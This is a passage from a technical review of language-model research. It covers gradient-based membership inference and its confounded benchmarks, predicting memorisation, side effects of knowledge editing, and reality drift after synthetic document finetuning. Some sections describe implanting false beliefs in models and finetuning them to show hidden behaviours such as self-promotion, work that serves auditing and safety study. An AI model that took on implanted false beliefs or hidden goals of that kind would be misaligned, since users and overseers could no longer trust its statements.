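2. Run the text through the model and backpropagate the loss once, without updating anything. Because B is zero, the gradient for A is zero too, so the method keeps only the gradient for B.
3. Summarise each of these gradients in eight numbers.
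4. Feed all the numbers to a small neural network trained on texts labelled as members or non-members.

If G is the gradient for the original weight matrix, the gradient for B is GAᵀ, up to a constant. This is G compressed by the random matrix A, so the score contains no information about LoRA training.

Two of the eight numbers measure size: the mean absolute entry and the largest row average. Two measure position: how far the top tenth of entries are from the middle of the matrix, by row and by column. The other four measure concentration: the share of the total held by the top tenth, the fraction of entries below one millionth, the standard deviation of the entries and the standard deviation of the row averages. For LLaMA-7B, with 32 layers, this makes 1,792 numbers per text. Computing them takes about a second, while computing the loss takes 0.07 seconds.

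On WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia texts, the gradient method reached an AUC of 0.96 with LLaMA-7B. The loss reached 0.69, and Min-k%++, which measures how improbable a text's least expected tokens are relative to the alternatives, reached 0.82. The gradient method had an advantage over Min-k%++, because Zhang and colleagues trained its classifier on 30 percent of the labelled data, while Min-k%++ uses no labels. A fairer comparison is with a method that finetunes the model on known non-members and measures the change in loss, which reached 0.92.

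They also trained a classifier without labeled data, using 310 texts for which Min-k%++ gave fairly confident predictions and treating those predictions as labels. The AUC for LLaMA-7B was 0.86. A classifier trained this way can still learn any other difference between the two groups of texts.

Some of the features look better suited to recognising kinds of text than to recognising whether the model has seen a text before. The fraction of entries below a fixed threshold, which differed most often between members and non-members, partly reflects the gradient's size, since shrinking every entry pushes more of them below the threshold. The rows and columns of these matrices have no natural order, so an entry's distance from the middle has no meaning in itself. It can still reflect which neurons a text engages, which presumably depends on the text's subject. Yet removing column position lowered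 the AUC more than removing any other feature, from 0.96 to 0.93.

The classifier also transferred poorly. When the researchers trained it on scientific papers and tested it on WikiMIA, the AUC fell to 0.66, and in the other direction it was 0.68. Training on both datasets restored it to 0.95. They take this as a sign that the method captures a general pattern of familiarity, but a classifier with labels from both datasets could also reach that score by learning each dataset's quirks.

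On web pages from the Pile, the AUC was only 0.57 to 0.59 across five models. The models (GPT-Neo, GPT-J, OPT, Pythia and LLaMA) are old and small by current standards. They date from 2021 to 2023, and the largest tested has about 7 billion weights.

Unlike GPT-Neo and Pythia, LLaMA-7B didn't train on the Pile, so there is little reason to think it had seen the Pile's training texts more often than its held-out texts. A method that detects only exposure should therefore have scored an AUC of about 0.5. Instead, this one scored 0.59 on web pages, 0.82 on medical papers and 0.95 on mathematics problems, most likely because the two sets of texts differ in some other way.

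### Telling members apart without the model

WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its non-members from articles written after the start of 2023. An article about an event in 2023 is easy to recognise from its words alone. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tested blind classifiers, which have no access to any language model, and found that they beat the best published results on several benchmarks. In *Leak It* (2026), a blind classifier that only weighted word counts reached an AUC of 0.970 on WikiMIA and caught 90 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, compared with 84 percent for Gradient Deviation Scores.

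Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem, so they deleted every year from the texts. The AUC of their gradient method then fell from 0.96 to 0.84, a smaller drop than that of Min-k%++, which fell from 0.82 to 0.59. But the edited texts still contained the names, events and turns of phrase that date an article. Running a blind classifier on them would have shown how much of the 0.84 these clues explain.

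Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) built the MIMIR benchmark in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* to avoid the difference in dates. MIMIR takes members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its held-out set. Nearly every method they tried scored below 0.6 in every domain except computer code. The loss scored about 0.50 on medical papers, whereas Zhang and colleagues report 0.78 for the same measure with a similar Pythia model, probably because they used an easier version of the benchmark.

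*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler flaw in MIMIR. If two copies of a rare document are both in the training set, deduplication removes one, but if both are in the held-out set, both stay, because the benchmark compares held-out texts only with training texts. The two sets then differ in ways that have nothing to do with any model. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, raised the same concern about removing duplicates after the fact and found differences between members and non-members in six datasets. *Leak It*'s word-counting classifier scored 0.646 on MIMIR, higher than Zhang and colleagues' method scored on the web pages, although the 0.646 isn't for web pages alone.

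Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the order of training. Pythia's developers shuffled its training texts and saved copies of the model during training. By step 97,000, the model was more than 95 percent of the way through its first pass over the data. The texts it had already been trained on can serve as members and the few that remained as non-members, and because of the shuffling, each text's group was a matter of chance. Blind classifiers should do no better than guessing on such a split, and they scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Six published membership tests scored in the same range on five models with up to 2.8 billion weights, and none did significantly better than guessing. None of the six uses gradients, so Gradient Deviation Scores have yet to be tested on a clean split of this kind.

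The signal is weak partly because, as Duan and colleagues point out, developers train large models on huge amounts of text and usually show them each text about once. Membership was easier to detect in models trained on repeated data, and the score rose with the number of repetitions. Another reason is that non-members share a lot of wording with the training data. In held-out Wikipedia texts from the Pile, 32.5 percent of seven-word runs also appear in the training set, as do 76.9 percent in code.

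*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that detection still works when the test pools evidence from many documents, which would suit a publisher with a large catalogue better than someone who has written a single article. The strongest known tests compare a model with many similar ones trained for reference. According to Wang and colleagues, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* showed that this can work even on pretraining data, but it requires pretraining many reference models.

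### Counting the copies

A yes-or-no label doesn't record how often a model met a text. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) instead counts how many times the text appears in the training data. The developers of OLMo-2 and Pythia publish their pretraining data, and a public index gives the number of exact copies of any sentence in each collection. The main test used sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six well-known novels. Most non-members, meaning sentences absent from the data, were the same kind of sentence with one word swapped for a near-synonym, and each was checked to confirm that it appeared nowhere in the data.

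If exposure lowers the loss, sentences with more copies in the training data should be easier to tell from sentences that aren't in it. With the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999. The AUC fell as the number of copies rose, the opposite of the prediction, but the differences are within the margin of error. Only famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, stood out, with an AUC of 0.83.

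Some sentences are easier to predict than others, whether or not a model was trained on them. Nik Khah controlled for this by running each sentence through both an OLMo-2 and a Pythia model. If one model's training data contains a sentence from *Moby Dick* a hundred times and the other's contains it ten times, the first model should have a lower loss on it. Over 747 sentences, each compared only with others from the same book, the difference in copies and the difference in loss had a rank correlation of −0.08 in the models with about 7 billion weights. This correlation has the expected sign but accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation.

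The signal is strong above about a thousand copies, but nearly all sentences with that many copies are famous in both collections. It is therefore impossible to tell whether "It is a truth universally acknowledged" is easy for the model because it trained on many copies or because of whatever else made the line famous.

The choice of non-members also made a large difference. When Nik Khah compared the famous lines with newly written modern prose instead of edited versions of themselves, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.94 with the same members. These figures are imprecise because there were only twelve famous lines. The edited sentences were also flawed as non-members, because the model gave a lower loss to the better word. The author's original had a lower loss than the edit in at least 92 percent of pairs, by about the same amount whether the original had one copy or a hundred. Comparing the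 loss on "350°F" and "450°F" in an otherwise identical recipe has the same flaw, since 350°F can get a lower loss even if the model has never been trained on the recipe.

Nik Khah tested only one measure that involves gradients, a sentence's resistance to unlearning. This is how slowly the sentence's loss rises when the weights are repeatedly moved in the direction that increases it. After the part that the starting loss could predict was removed, resistance had an AUC of 0.54 on the famous lines and 0.40 on a sample of ordinary ones, so it added nothing to the starting loss.

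That result bears on *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026), which takes a single step of this kind and measures how far the model's last hidden activation and its outputs move. The paper reports much better detection than older methods. But its models were first finetuned on the members, "to induce strong memorization", and some of its non-members were questions paired with wrong answers. A model could tell those apart from members by knowing the right answer. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the effect, with members drifting less than non-members in the abstract but more in the introduction.

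Nik Khah did not test the size, position or concentration of gradients. The results still have implications for size, because the loss nearly determines the gradient at the output matrix. Since the loss is flat up to a thousand copies, gradient size there is unlikely to give a strong signal. No similar argument covers position or concentration, which could in principle respond to exposure when the loss doesn't. However, the problem with the choice of non-members affects any detector, because it comes from the texts being compared. A larger model might also behave differently. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the gap between originals and edits began to grow with the number of copies, with a correlation of 0.21.

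### Predicting what a model will memorise

Gradients do better at predicting which texts a model will memorise during finetuning. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) finetuned models on a million short texts from each of six sources. They counted a text as memorised if the finetuned model, given the text's first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly, and they excluded texts that the original model could reproduce. They then trained classifiers to predict which texts would be memorised, using only measurements on the original model.

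The loss features were the model's average surprise at a text and how much that surprise varied between tokens. The gradient features were the gradient's size and the drop in loss after one small training step on the text. The AUCs for Pythia, with 1.4 billion weights, were:

| Source of the texts | Share memorised | Loss features | Gradient features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.015% | 0.962 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
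| Books | 0.053% | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Mathematics | 0.31% | 0.927 | 0.950 | 0.983 |
| Code | 2.56% | 0.897 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.09% | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| Email | 4.59% | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.985 |

Gradient features predict memorisation about as well as loss features, and usually slightly better. Using all the features together helps most on mathematics and conversations, so the two kinds aren't interchangeable. Removing the tenth of code texts predicted most likely to be memorised cut memorisation in a Qwen model from 3.72 to 1.87 percent, while removing a random tenth hardly changed it.

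These results concern future memorisation, and they say nothing directly about whether a model has already met a text. The signs even point in different directions. For a small step of size η along the gradient g,

loss after the step ≈ loss before − η‖g‖²

so the drop in loss is, to a first approximation, the squared size of the gradient. In the web pages, books, mathematics and code, between 39 and 78 percent of memorised texts had a drop in the top quarter for texts with a similar starting loss. A large gradient relative to the loss therefore marks a text that the model is ready to memorise. Membership tests treat a small gradient as the sign of a text it has met.

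Borkar and colleagues did look at past training, by counting how often short fragments of each text appear in the Pile, on which Pythia had trained. For web pages with a very low starting loss, the median count was about 40,800, compared with 6 or fewer for the rest. These pages are easy to predict because their phrases are so common. Among code texts with similar starting losses, those with the largest drops in loss had a median count of 637 and those with the smallest had 114. The gradient thus seems to carry some information about the training data that the loss lacks. But at a given loss, more overlap went with a larger gradient, the opposite of what the simple account of familiar text predicts. A text can also share many fragments with the Pile without the model having met the whole text.

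### Subtracting what any model could guess

Counterfactual memorisation is the cleanest way to distinguish between what a model learned from a text and what any decent model could guess. It compares how well models trained with and without the text predict it. This takes new training runs for every text or group of texts, so researchers have looked for substitutes that need less compute.

Gradient uniqueness measures how far a text's gradient differs from the gradients of other texts. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, define it at each training step, for a text with gradient g, as

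uniqueness = gᵀS⁻¹g, with S = Σ gₖgₖᵀ + λI

where the sum covers the other texts, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. Suppose gradients had only two entries, λ were 1 and three other texts had gradients of (3, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 1). S would then have 26 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A text with gradient (2, 0) would score 4/26, or 0.15, because others already push that way. One with gradient (0, 2) would score 4/2, or 2, although its gradient is no larger. Added up over training, the score gives an upper bound on how much the finished model can reveal about whether the text was in its training set.

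For a real model, S would have as many rows as the model has weights. Abdelghafar and colleagues showed that the same score can be computed from a much smaller matrix, which has one row for each text in the training batch and contains the dot products of the texts' gradients. Computing it made each GPT-2 training step take about 11 percent longer.

They tested the score by finetuning GPT-2 on 200 well-known facts and 200 absurd claims, such as that Mount Everest is a crashed spacecraft. The absurd claims tended to score higher. Given the first 12 tokens of each sentence, the model exactly completed all 20 of the highest-scoring sentences, compared with 7 of the top 20 by counterfactual memorisation and 5 and 9 in two random sets of 20. Part of this success is because absurd claims were easier to complete in general, but the score also picked out the ones the model could complete.

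Uniqueness requires the gradients from the training run, so a developer can use it to find texts at risk of leaking, but an outsider with only the finished model can't. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, propose another substitute that takes little compute but also requires access to the training run. It adds up the gradient with respect to each input throughout training. Uniqueness would also be a poor guide to synthetic document finetuning. When thousands of documents push a model towards 450°F, their gradients are much alike, so each document may score low even though together they change what the model says.

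Prior-aware memorisation needs only forward passes through a finished model, and no gradients. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, split a training text into an opening p and a continuation s, and compute

P(s | p) / P(s)

The denominator is the average probability of the continuation after 5,000 random openings from the training data. A text counts as memorised only if its continuation is likely enough to come up after its own opening and the ratio is high. If a name has probability 0.02 after its own opening and 0.01 after random ones, the ratio is 2, and the model probably just gives the name a fairly high probability after any opening. If its probability after random openings is instead 0.00001, the ratio is 2,000.

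In the largest OPT and LLaMA models, between 55 and 90 percent of the sequences that count as memorised under older definitions failed this test. About 40 percent of the sequences in a set where each occurs only once in the Pile also failed. Across 50 Wikipedia passages, the logarithm of the ratio correlated with counterfactual memorisation at 0.71.

The ratio corrects for continuations that are common everywhere, but not for those that anyone could predict from the opening. "Wednesday" is far more likely after "Monday, Tuesday" than after a random opening, and this doesn't depend on any particular text. Tiwari and colleagues also apply the ratio only to texts already known to be in the training data, to explain why a model can reproduce them. A high ratio therefore isn't proof that a model has seen a text.

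### What a sound test of exposure needs

In the best design, researchers randomly choose which new texts to add to the training data, add some once and others many times, and leave comparable texts out. Nik Khah notes that this requires a pretraining run, although a researcher who finetunes a model can do it with almost no extra resources. If the developers have published the training order, the next best option is to split the texts into those that came earlier in training and those that came later, though some of the signal may then come from how recently the model was trained on a text.

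Each score needs several comparisons on the same texts. A classifier without access to the model should score 0.5, and so should the detector when it is run on a model that trained on neither set. LLaMA's scores on the Pile would have failed the second check. For a gradient method, the most important comparison is with the same classifier trained on the same labels but given only the loss at each token. Borkar and colleagues made this comparison when predicting future memorisation, but Zhang and colleagues used labels in only one of their loss-based baselines, the one that finetunes the model.

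A model may also have trained on a fact without having trained on the particular sentence used to test for it. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in texts that a model had trained on, membership tests classified the edited texts as non-members, often more firmly than they did real non-members. An auditor who suspects that someone implanted the 450°F claim will rarely have the original documents. A small gradient on a sentence the auditor wrote would show that the model predicts the claim well, which the loss already shows.

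Synthetic documents could separate exposure to a text from exposure to the fact it states. Researchers could finetune a model on a random half of the 40,000 cake documents, then compute gradients for both halves and for documents in the same style that give the temperature as 350°F. If the unused half looked as familiar as the used half, and the 350°F documents looked less familiar, the gradients would be detecting exposure to the fact rather than to the particular text.

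## How an edit spreads to other knowledge

If someone edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should also place the tower in Italy and stop directing visitors to Paris to see it. It should still place the Louvre in Paris and give the tower's correct height. Researchers call the changes that should follow from an edit ripple effects. Locality, or specificity, is how well an edit leaves everything else unchanged.

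Which other beliefs an edit should change is partly a matter of judgement. A model edited to believe that cakes bake best at 450°F should also expect shorter baking times, but it is less clear whether it should raise the temperature for muffins.

### Success, generalisation and locality

Most studies of knowledge editing report three scores. Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the edited question. Generalisation is the same share when the question is reworded. Specificity is the share of other facts that keep their original answers.

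Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, compute each score in a lenient and a strict version. For a fact that should stay the same, the lenient test requires only that the original answer be more probable than the edit's new answer, while the strict test requires it to be the model's top prediction. Suppose that after the Eiffel Tower edit, the model gives Milan a 40 percent probability of being the Louvre's city, Paris 20 percent and Rome 10 percent. The Louvre passes the lenient test because Paris is more probable than Rome, but it fails the strict test because the model's top answer is Milan. In one of the models they edited, 82 percent of the other facts about the edited subject passed the lenient test, but only 25 percent passed the strict one.

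None of these scores measures ripple effects. The RippleEdits benchmark tests for them, and also includes questions whose answers shouldn't change. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* that editing methods typically got over 90 percent of the edited facts right but struggled to reach 50 percent on the ripple questions.

### Comparing the gradients of two facts

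If two facts depend on the same weights, an edit that alters those weights should change both. Qin and colleagues based a measure called GradSim on this idea, which compares the gradients of the two facts.

Let g(A) and g(B) be the gradients of the loss on facts A and B. One training step of size η on fact A changes the weights by −η·g(A). To estimate the effect on B, multiply each weight's change by B's rate for that weight and add up the results:

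change in the loss on B ≈ −η · (g(A) · g(B))

Suppose a model has only two weights, with g(A) = (3, 1) and η = 0.1. The step then changes the weights by (−0.3, −0.1). If B's gradient is (2, 0), its loss falls by about 0.6, and B becomes more probable along with A. For a fact with gradient (−1, 3), the loss stays about the same because the contributions from the two weights cancel. For a fact with gradient (−2, 1), the loss rises by about 0.5.

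GradSim divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them:

GradSim(A, B) = g(A) · g(B) / (‖g(A)‖ · ‖g(B)‖)

In the example, the three facts have cosines of 0.95, 0 and −0.71 with A. Qin and colleagues use gradients of the answers' probabilities instead of their losses, but this leaves the cosine unchanged. Computing the cosine involves dividing by the gradients' lengths, which discards information about how much a fact will change.

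The estimate works only for small steps, because the gradients change as the weights move. Say the loss on B is x², where x is the first weight minus its best value, and x starts at 1. The gradient is 2, as before. With η = 0.1, the step takes x to 0.7 and lowers the loss by 0.51, close to the predicted 0.6. With η = 1, the step takes x to −2, and the loss rises from 1 to 4, although the formula predicts a fall of 6.

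An edit that overrides a well-known fact is a large change. ROME and MEMIT, the two methods in the GradSim experiments, also calculate their weight changes directly instead of following the gradient. GradSim uses the gradients of the original answers, while an edit pushes the model towards a new answer. The derivation makes GradSim plausible, but only experiments can show whether it predicts the effects of real edits.

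Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. For each ripple question, they recorded how often the right answer appeared in 50 sampled responses, how much its log probability had risen, and the ratio of that rise to the rise for the edited fact. GradSim correlated positively with all three measures, with correlations of up to 0.85. The results formed two clusters, which the researchers think correspond to successful and failed edits. The gap between clusters could produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicted little within each one, so 0.85 may overstate how well it ranks individual facts.

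Some edits spread in ways that make no sense. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", because the statement and its negation had very similar gradients. (The paper's abstract links this failure to low GradSim, but its results show high GradSim.) The models could also answer "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. For that question, "Syria" had a much higher GradSim with the edited fact than the right answer, "Arabic".

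Edits also carried over poorly between Chinese and English in the bilingual model Baichuan, where the GradSim between the two versions of a fact was close to zero. False facts carried over between languages much better in Slocum and colleagues' SDF models, but those models were also newer and much larger, so the training method may not be the reason.

On RippleEdits questions whose answers should stay the same, GradSim had no significant correlation with the change in the answer's log probability. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that GradSim is specific to ripple effects. But the result also fits poorly with their explanation, since shared weights should spread unwanted changes as easily as wanted ones. Perhaps there was too little variation to predict because ROME and MEMIT are designed to protect other associations. GradSim can help predict whether changing the tower's city will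 also change its country, but there is little evidence that it can identify the unrelated facts an edit will damage.

### Which facts an edit damages

Side effects are hard to study in a real model because nobody has a full list of what it knows. Takahashi and colleagues therefore invented a small world with 200 entities and 50 relations and trained six GPT-2-style models on it until they knew about 99 percent of its facts. In one version of this world, connections were equally likely between any two entities. In the other, a few entities had many connections, as famous people and places do.

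The researchers then edited single facts with ROME. Under the strict test, every model retained at least 99 percent of facts with the same relation but a different subject, but only 17 to 57 percent of the other facts about the edited subject. In the Eiffel Tower example, a model would still place other towers where it did before, but it might lose the Eiffel Tower's height and architect.

ROME can damage other facts about the same subject because they share much of the key that the edit targets. Takahashi and colleagues found that the matrix ROME adds acted between 1.2 and 5 times as strongly on facts about the same subject as on facts with the same relation. A locality test with questions only about other subjects, such as other towers, would miss most of this damage.

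Edits to well-connected subjects did the most harm. In the world with a few highly connected entities, the correlation between a subject's number of connections and the drop in accuracy was 0.82 to 0.94, depending on the model. It was about 0.3 in the world where connections were spread more evenly. Part of the correlation probably arises because an edit that mostly damages facts about its own subject has more facts to damage when the subject is well connected. It is still a reason to expect more side effects from an edit about France than from one about a small village.

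Facts about the same subject were more likely to change if their relation resembled the edited one. The facts that changed also tended to be ones where a small shift in the subject's vector produced a large shift in the model's final activation.

### Measuring drift without test questions

All these scores depend on someone writing the right questions. Comparing the model's activations before and after the edit is one way to avoid this.

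Takahashi and colleagues tried a simple version called edit intensity, the distance between the subject's activation at the edited layer before and after the edit. In the world with a few highly connected entities, its correlation with the drop in accuracy was 0.64 in the 6-layer model, 0.71 in the 12-layer model and −0.05 in the 24-layer model. This suggests it would be a poor predictor for current models, which often have more than 24 layers.

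Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, look at a wider region around the fact with a benchmark called EVK-Bench. It takes four steps:

1. Take a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and look up the vector for each token.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for the subject, the relation or the whole sentence. The result is a set of inputs close to the original that may not correspond to any actual text.
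3. Run each noisy input through both the original and the edited model.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the two models' last activations, and multiply the average by 100.

The result is called embedding stability, and a score of 100 means that the edits left the direction of these activations unchanged. Text stability is the same calculation on ordinary prompts related to the edited facts. With a Llama 3 model of 8 billion weights, the scores after 1,000 edits were:

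| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Embedding stability | Text stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 6.7 | 10.0 | 90.0 | 100 | 100 |
| ROME | 75.1 | 70.6 | 45.2 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| MEMIT | 94.3 | 90.3 | 70.1 | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.6 | 91.8 | 77.2 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| AlphaEdit with a stability penalty | 98.8 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 84.4 | 74.7 |

ROME looks worst partly because it made its edits one at a time, while the other methods made them in batches of 100. AlphaEdit preserved the answers to specificity questions much better than MEMIT did, but their embedding stability was almost the same. So the benchmark measures something the usual questions don't, but it isn't obvious that a low score means harm. An activation can change direction without changing the answer, and Liu and colleagues don't say how low the score can fall before answers get worse.

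The larger problem is that EVK-Bench counts every change as damage. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome ought to change the model's activations for inputs very close to "the Eiffel Tower", and an edit with good ripple effects ought to change more of them. The last row of the table shows the trade-off. Liu and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on noisy inputs. This raised specificity but slightly lowered generalisation, and it lowered a score for how well the edit holds up in longer texts from 32.1 to 30.3. The penalty trains the model on the same kind of input as the benchmark, so the rise in specificity is better evidence of an improvement than the rise in embedding stability.

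### What happens over thousands of edits

A single edit may do little harm, but keeping a model up to date requires many. Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, made 2,000 successive edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with each of four methods, including ROME, MEMIT and MEND. They tracked the Frobenius norm of each edited matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

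The norm grew with every method, while the model's performance on other tasks got worse. Adding a matrix doesn't have to increase the norm. If W is the old matrix and D the change, then

‖W + D‖² = ‖W‖² + 2⟨W, D⟩ + ‖D‖²

where ⟨W, D⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The last term is always positive, so the norm falls only if D points far enough against W to outweigh it. Edits about unrelated facts have no particular reason to do so, which probably explains at least some of the growth.

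Gupta and colleagues edited layer 17 of GPT-2 XL with ROME, then ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through the model. The average length of the residual stream vectors was unchanged up to layer 17, but it fell in later layers, to almost half its original value at layer 40 after 2,000 edits. Follow-up work they cite attributes this to the edited layer's output growing while the output of later layers shrinks, which gives the edited layer more influence over the result.

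The activations also moved to a different region. Before editing, linear classifiers could tell the activations of any two layers apart almost perfectly. After 2,000 edits, the same classifiers often assigned activations from the later layers to the wrong layer. A truth probe trained on the original model could fail in the same way, so researchers probing a heavily edited model should retrain the probe or at least check that it still works on ordinary facts.

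A growing norm isn't harmful in itself. It also grew when other researchers trained all the weights of a Llama 2 model, including during further pretraining on 20 billion tokens of Python code, without harming performance. Gupta and colleagues think repeated editing does harm because it enlarges only a few matrices, whereas ordinary training makes them all grow together. They report that a follow-up method, ENCORE, solved the problem with regularisation (extra terms that penalise unwanted changes), allowing much longer series of edits.

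Liu and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL suggest that constraining an edit prevents some kinds of damage better than others. After 1,000 edits with MEMIT, the model's fluency score fell from 627 to 542. With AlphaEdit, which constrains the edits, it fell only to 607, so the constraint prevented about three-quarters of the loss. But the model lost almost as much of its other knowledge with AlphaEdit as with MEMIT. Specificity fell from 78.7 to 70.1 with AlphaEdit and to 67.6 with MEMIT, and embedding stability was 67.7 with AlphaEdit and 65.3 with MEMIT.

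### Using gradients to choose the layer

Most mechanistic methods edit one layer or a few neighbouring ones, and the choice of layer affects both how well the edit works and what else it changes. Researchers usually choose using causal tracing, Meng and colleagues' procedure for finding where a model retrieves a fact, because it seems natural to edit the fact there.

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) describes evidence that causal tracing doesn't work for choosing which layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing scores were often poorly correlated with editing success, and that the choice of layer predicted success better than the scores did.

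Datta and colleagues' results fit this finding. They edited each fact at every layer in turn to find its best layer, then compared the results with those from using one fixed layer for a whole dataset. For GPT-2 XL on ZsRE, a set of simple questions, editing at the fixed layer produced the new answer 99.9 percent of the time, and editing at each fact's best layer produced it 100 percent of the time. The gap was largest for biographies, at 83 percent for the fixed layer and 89 percent for the best layer. The best fixed layer also depended more on the model than on the dataset. A single layer would be unlikely to work so well for so many facts if the place where a model retrieves a fact determined where to edit it.

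To find this layer without trying them all, the researchers use the dot product from the GradSim derivation. For each layer, they compute the gradients for the old and the new answer to the same question, using only that layer's weights. They add up the dot products over a sample of edits and choose the layer with the highest total:

score of layer L = sum over edits of g_L(old answer) · g_L(new answer)

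Maximising this score is strange, because a positive dot product means that a step towards "Rome" also makes "Paris" more likely, while the edit is supposed to separate them. The score may work because it is high for layers that respond strongly to the question, whatever the answer.

It works to some extent, and it is at least 30 times faster than trying every layer. On a combined score, the layers it chose in GPT-2 XL beat those chosen by causal tracing by 1.9 percent on average. The gain over random layers was larger, but uneven. In GPT-2 XL, accuracy on reworded ZsRE questions rose from 59 to 82 percent, but locality fell slightly, from 97 to 95 percent, and accuracy on questions that require using the new fact stayed at 48 percent. Locality also fell in a Gemma model, from 80 to 77 percent. The gradients helped find layers where edits succeed, but editing those layers wasn't consistently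 better at leaving unrelated knowledge unchanged.

### When finetuning blurs fact and fiction

Synthetic document finetuning changes many of a model's layers, and it can affect beliefs well beyond the implanted fact. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that this finetuning can make a model treat invented things as real, even when the documents never mention them. They call this reality drift.

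Their test asks, for example, "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and reads the probabilities of the next word. The model's belief that an entity e is real is

p(e) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

averaged over several wordings and system prompts. If the model gives "real" a probability of 0.3 and "fictional" 0.1, then p(e) is 0.75. Reality separation is the average for real entities minus the average for fictional ones:

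separation = mean p(e) over real entities − mean p(e) over fictional entities

A model that always distinguishes them scores 1, or 100 percent. The test uses famous fictional names and made-up names that the model can't have seen.

Nutter and colleagues finetuned chat models on documents that describe an AI system with one of four hidden behaviours, such as promoting itself. Before this finetuning, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1 percent chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3 percent chance. Afterwards, the figures were 55 and 53 percent.

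They suspected that the documents were interfering with post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. To avoid this, they trained the LoRA addition on the base model and then added it to the assistant's weights, a method called grafting. The table gives averages over the four behaviours, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Model | Belief in entities invented for the documents | Separation of real from made-up | Decisiveness | Target behaviour |
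|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 25 | 87 | 65 | 25 |
| Finetuned as an assistant | 95 | 31 | 33 | 61 |
| Grafted | 98 | 70 | 45 | 54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 39 | 78 | 85 | 27 |
| Finetuned as an assistant | 95 | 23 | 42 | 75 |
| Grafted | 98 | 66 | 73 | 43 |

Decisiveness measures how firm the model's preferences are. If P is the probability that the model prefers one item to another, the score is the average of |2P − 1| over many pairs, which is 0 for a model that chooses at random.

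Grafting prevented much of the damage while implanting the belief just as strongly. However, the grafted Llama model also showed much less of the target behaviour, so part of the benefit could come from a weaker change. An experiment with five false facts addresses this objection by comparing the grafted model with an earlier stage of ordinary finetuning, when the false facts were about equally strong. The grafted model still had a separation of 81, compared with 60 for the ordinarily finetuned model and 87 for the original.

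Tests on OLMo-3, whose developers published its intermediate stages, support the explanation about post-training. Additions trained at any stage after instruction tuning began lowered the final model's separation from 72 to between 42 and 49. An addition trained before instruction tuning left the separation at 70.

An easier remedy is to start every document with the tag that Slocum and colleagues used. In Nutter and colleagues' Qwen models, the tag lowered average belief in made-up entities from 59 to 28 percent, but it also weakened the target behaviour by about 13 points. Researchers who want the model to recall the implanted fact readily may leave the tag out, as Højmark and Scheurer (2026) did in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*. Researchers who do so have more reason to check for drift.

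Taking the difference between two averages can't fully cancel a general preference for the word "real". If real entities already score 95 percent, a model that becomes more inclined to say "real" about everything can raise their score by only 5 points, while made-up entities have far more room to rise. This preference alone could therefore look like reality drift. Truth probes, which don't depend on the model's choice between the two words, also showed a loss of separation between real and fictional entities, from 30 to 10 points in the Qwen models. But the main change in the probe readings was that real entities looked less real, whereas in the word test fictional ones looked more real, so the two measures differ on how the model's distinction between reality and fiction weakens.

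Sutradhar and Roger used the word test to compare ordinary SDF with their prompt-conditioned version, which takes its facts from a tag in the prompt. They matched each fictional entity with a real one of the same type, such as the invented mineral orrenite with olivine. For invented entities, the original Qwen3-8B had a separation of 0.94. This fell to an average of 0.62 in 25 models that had each learned one false fact, but only to 0.84 in the prompt-conditioned model. Nearly all of the loss came from the models believing in invented entities, since p(e) for real ones stayed at about 0.95. All the models scored about the same as the original on standard knowledge and mathematics tests, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

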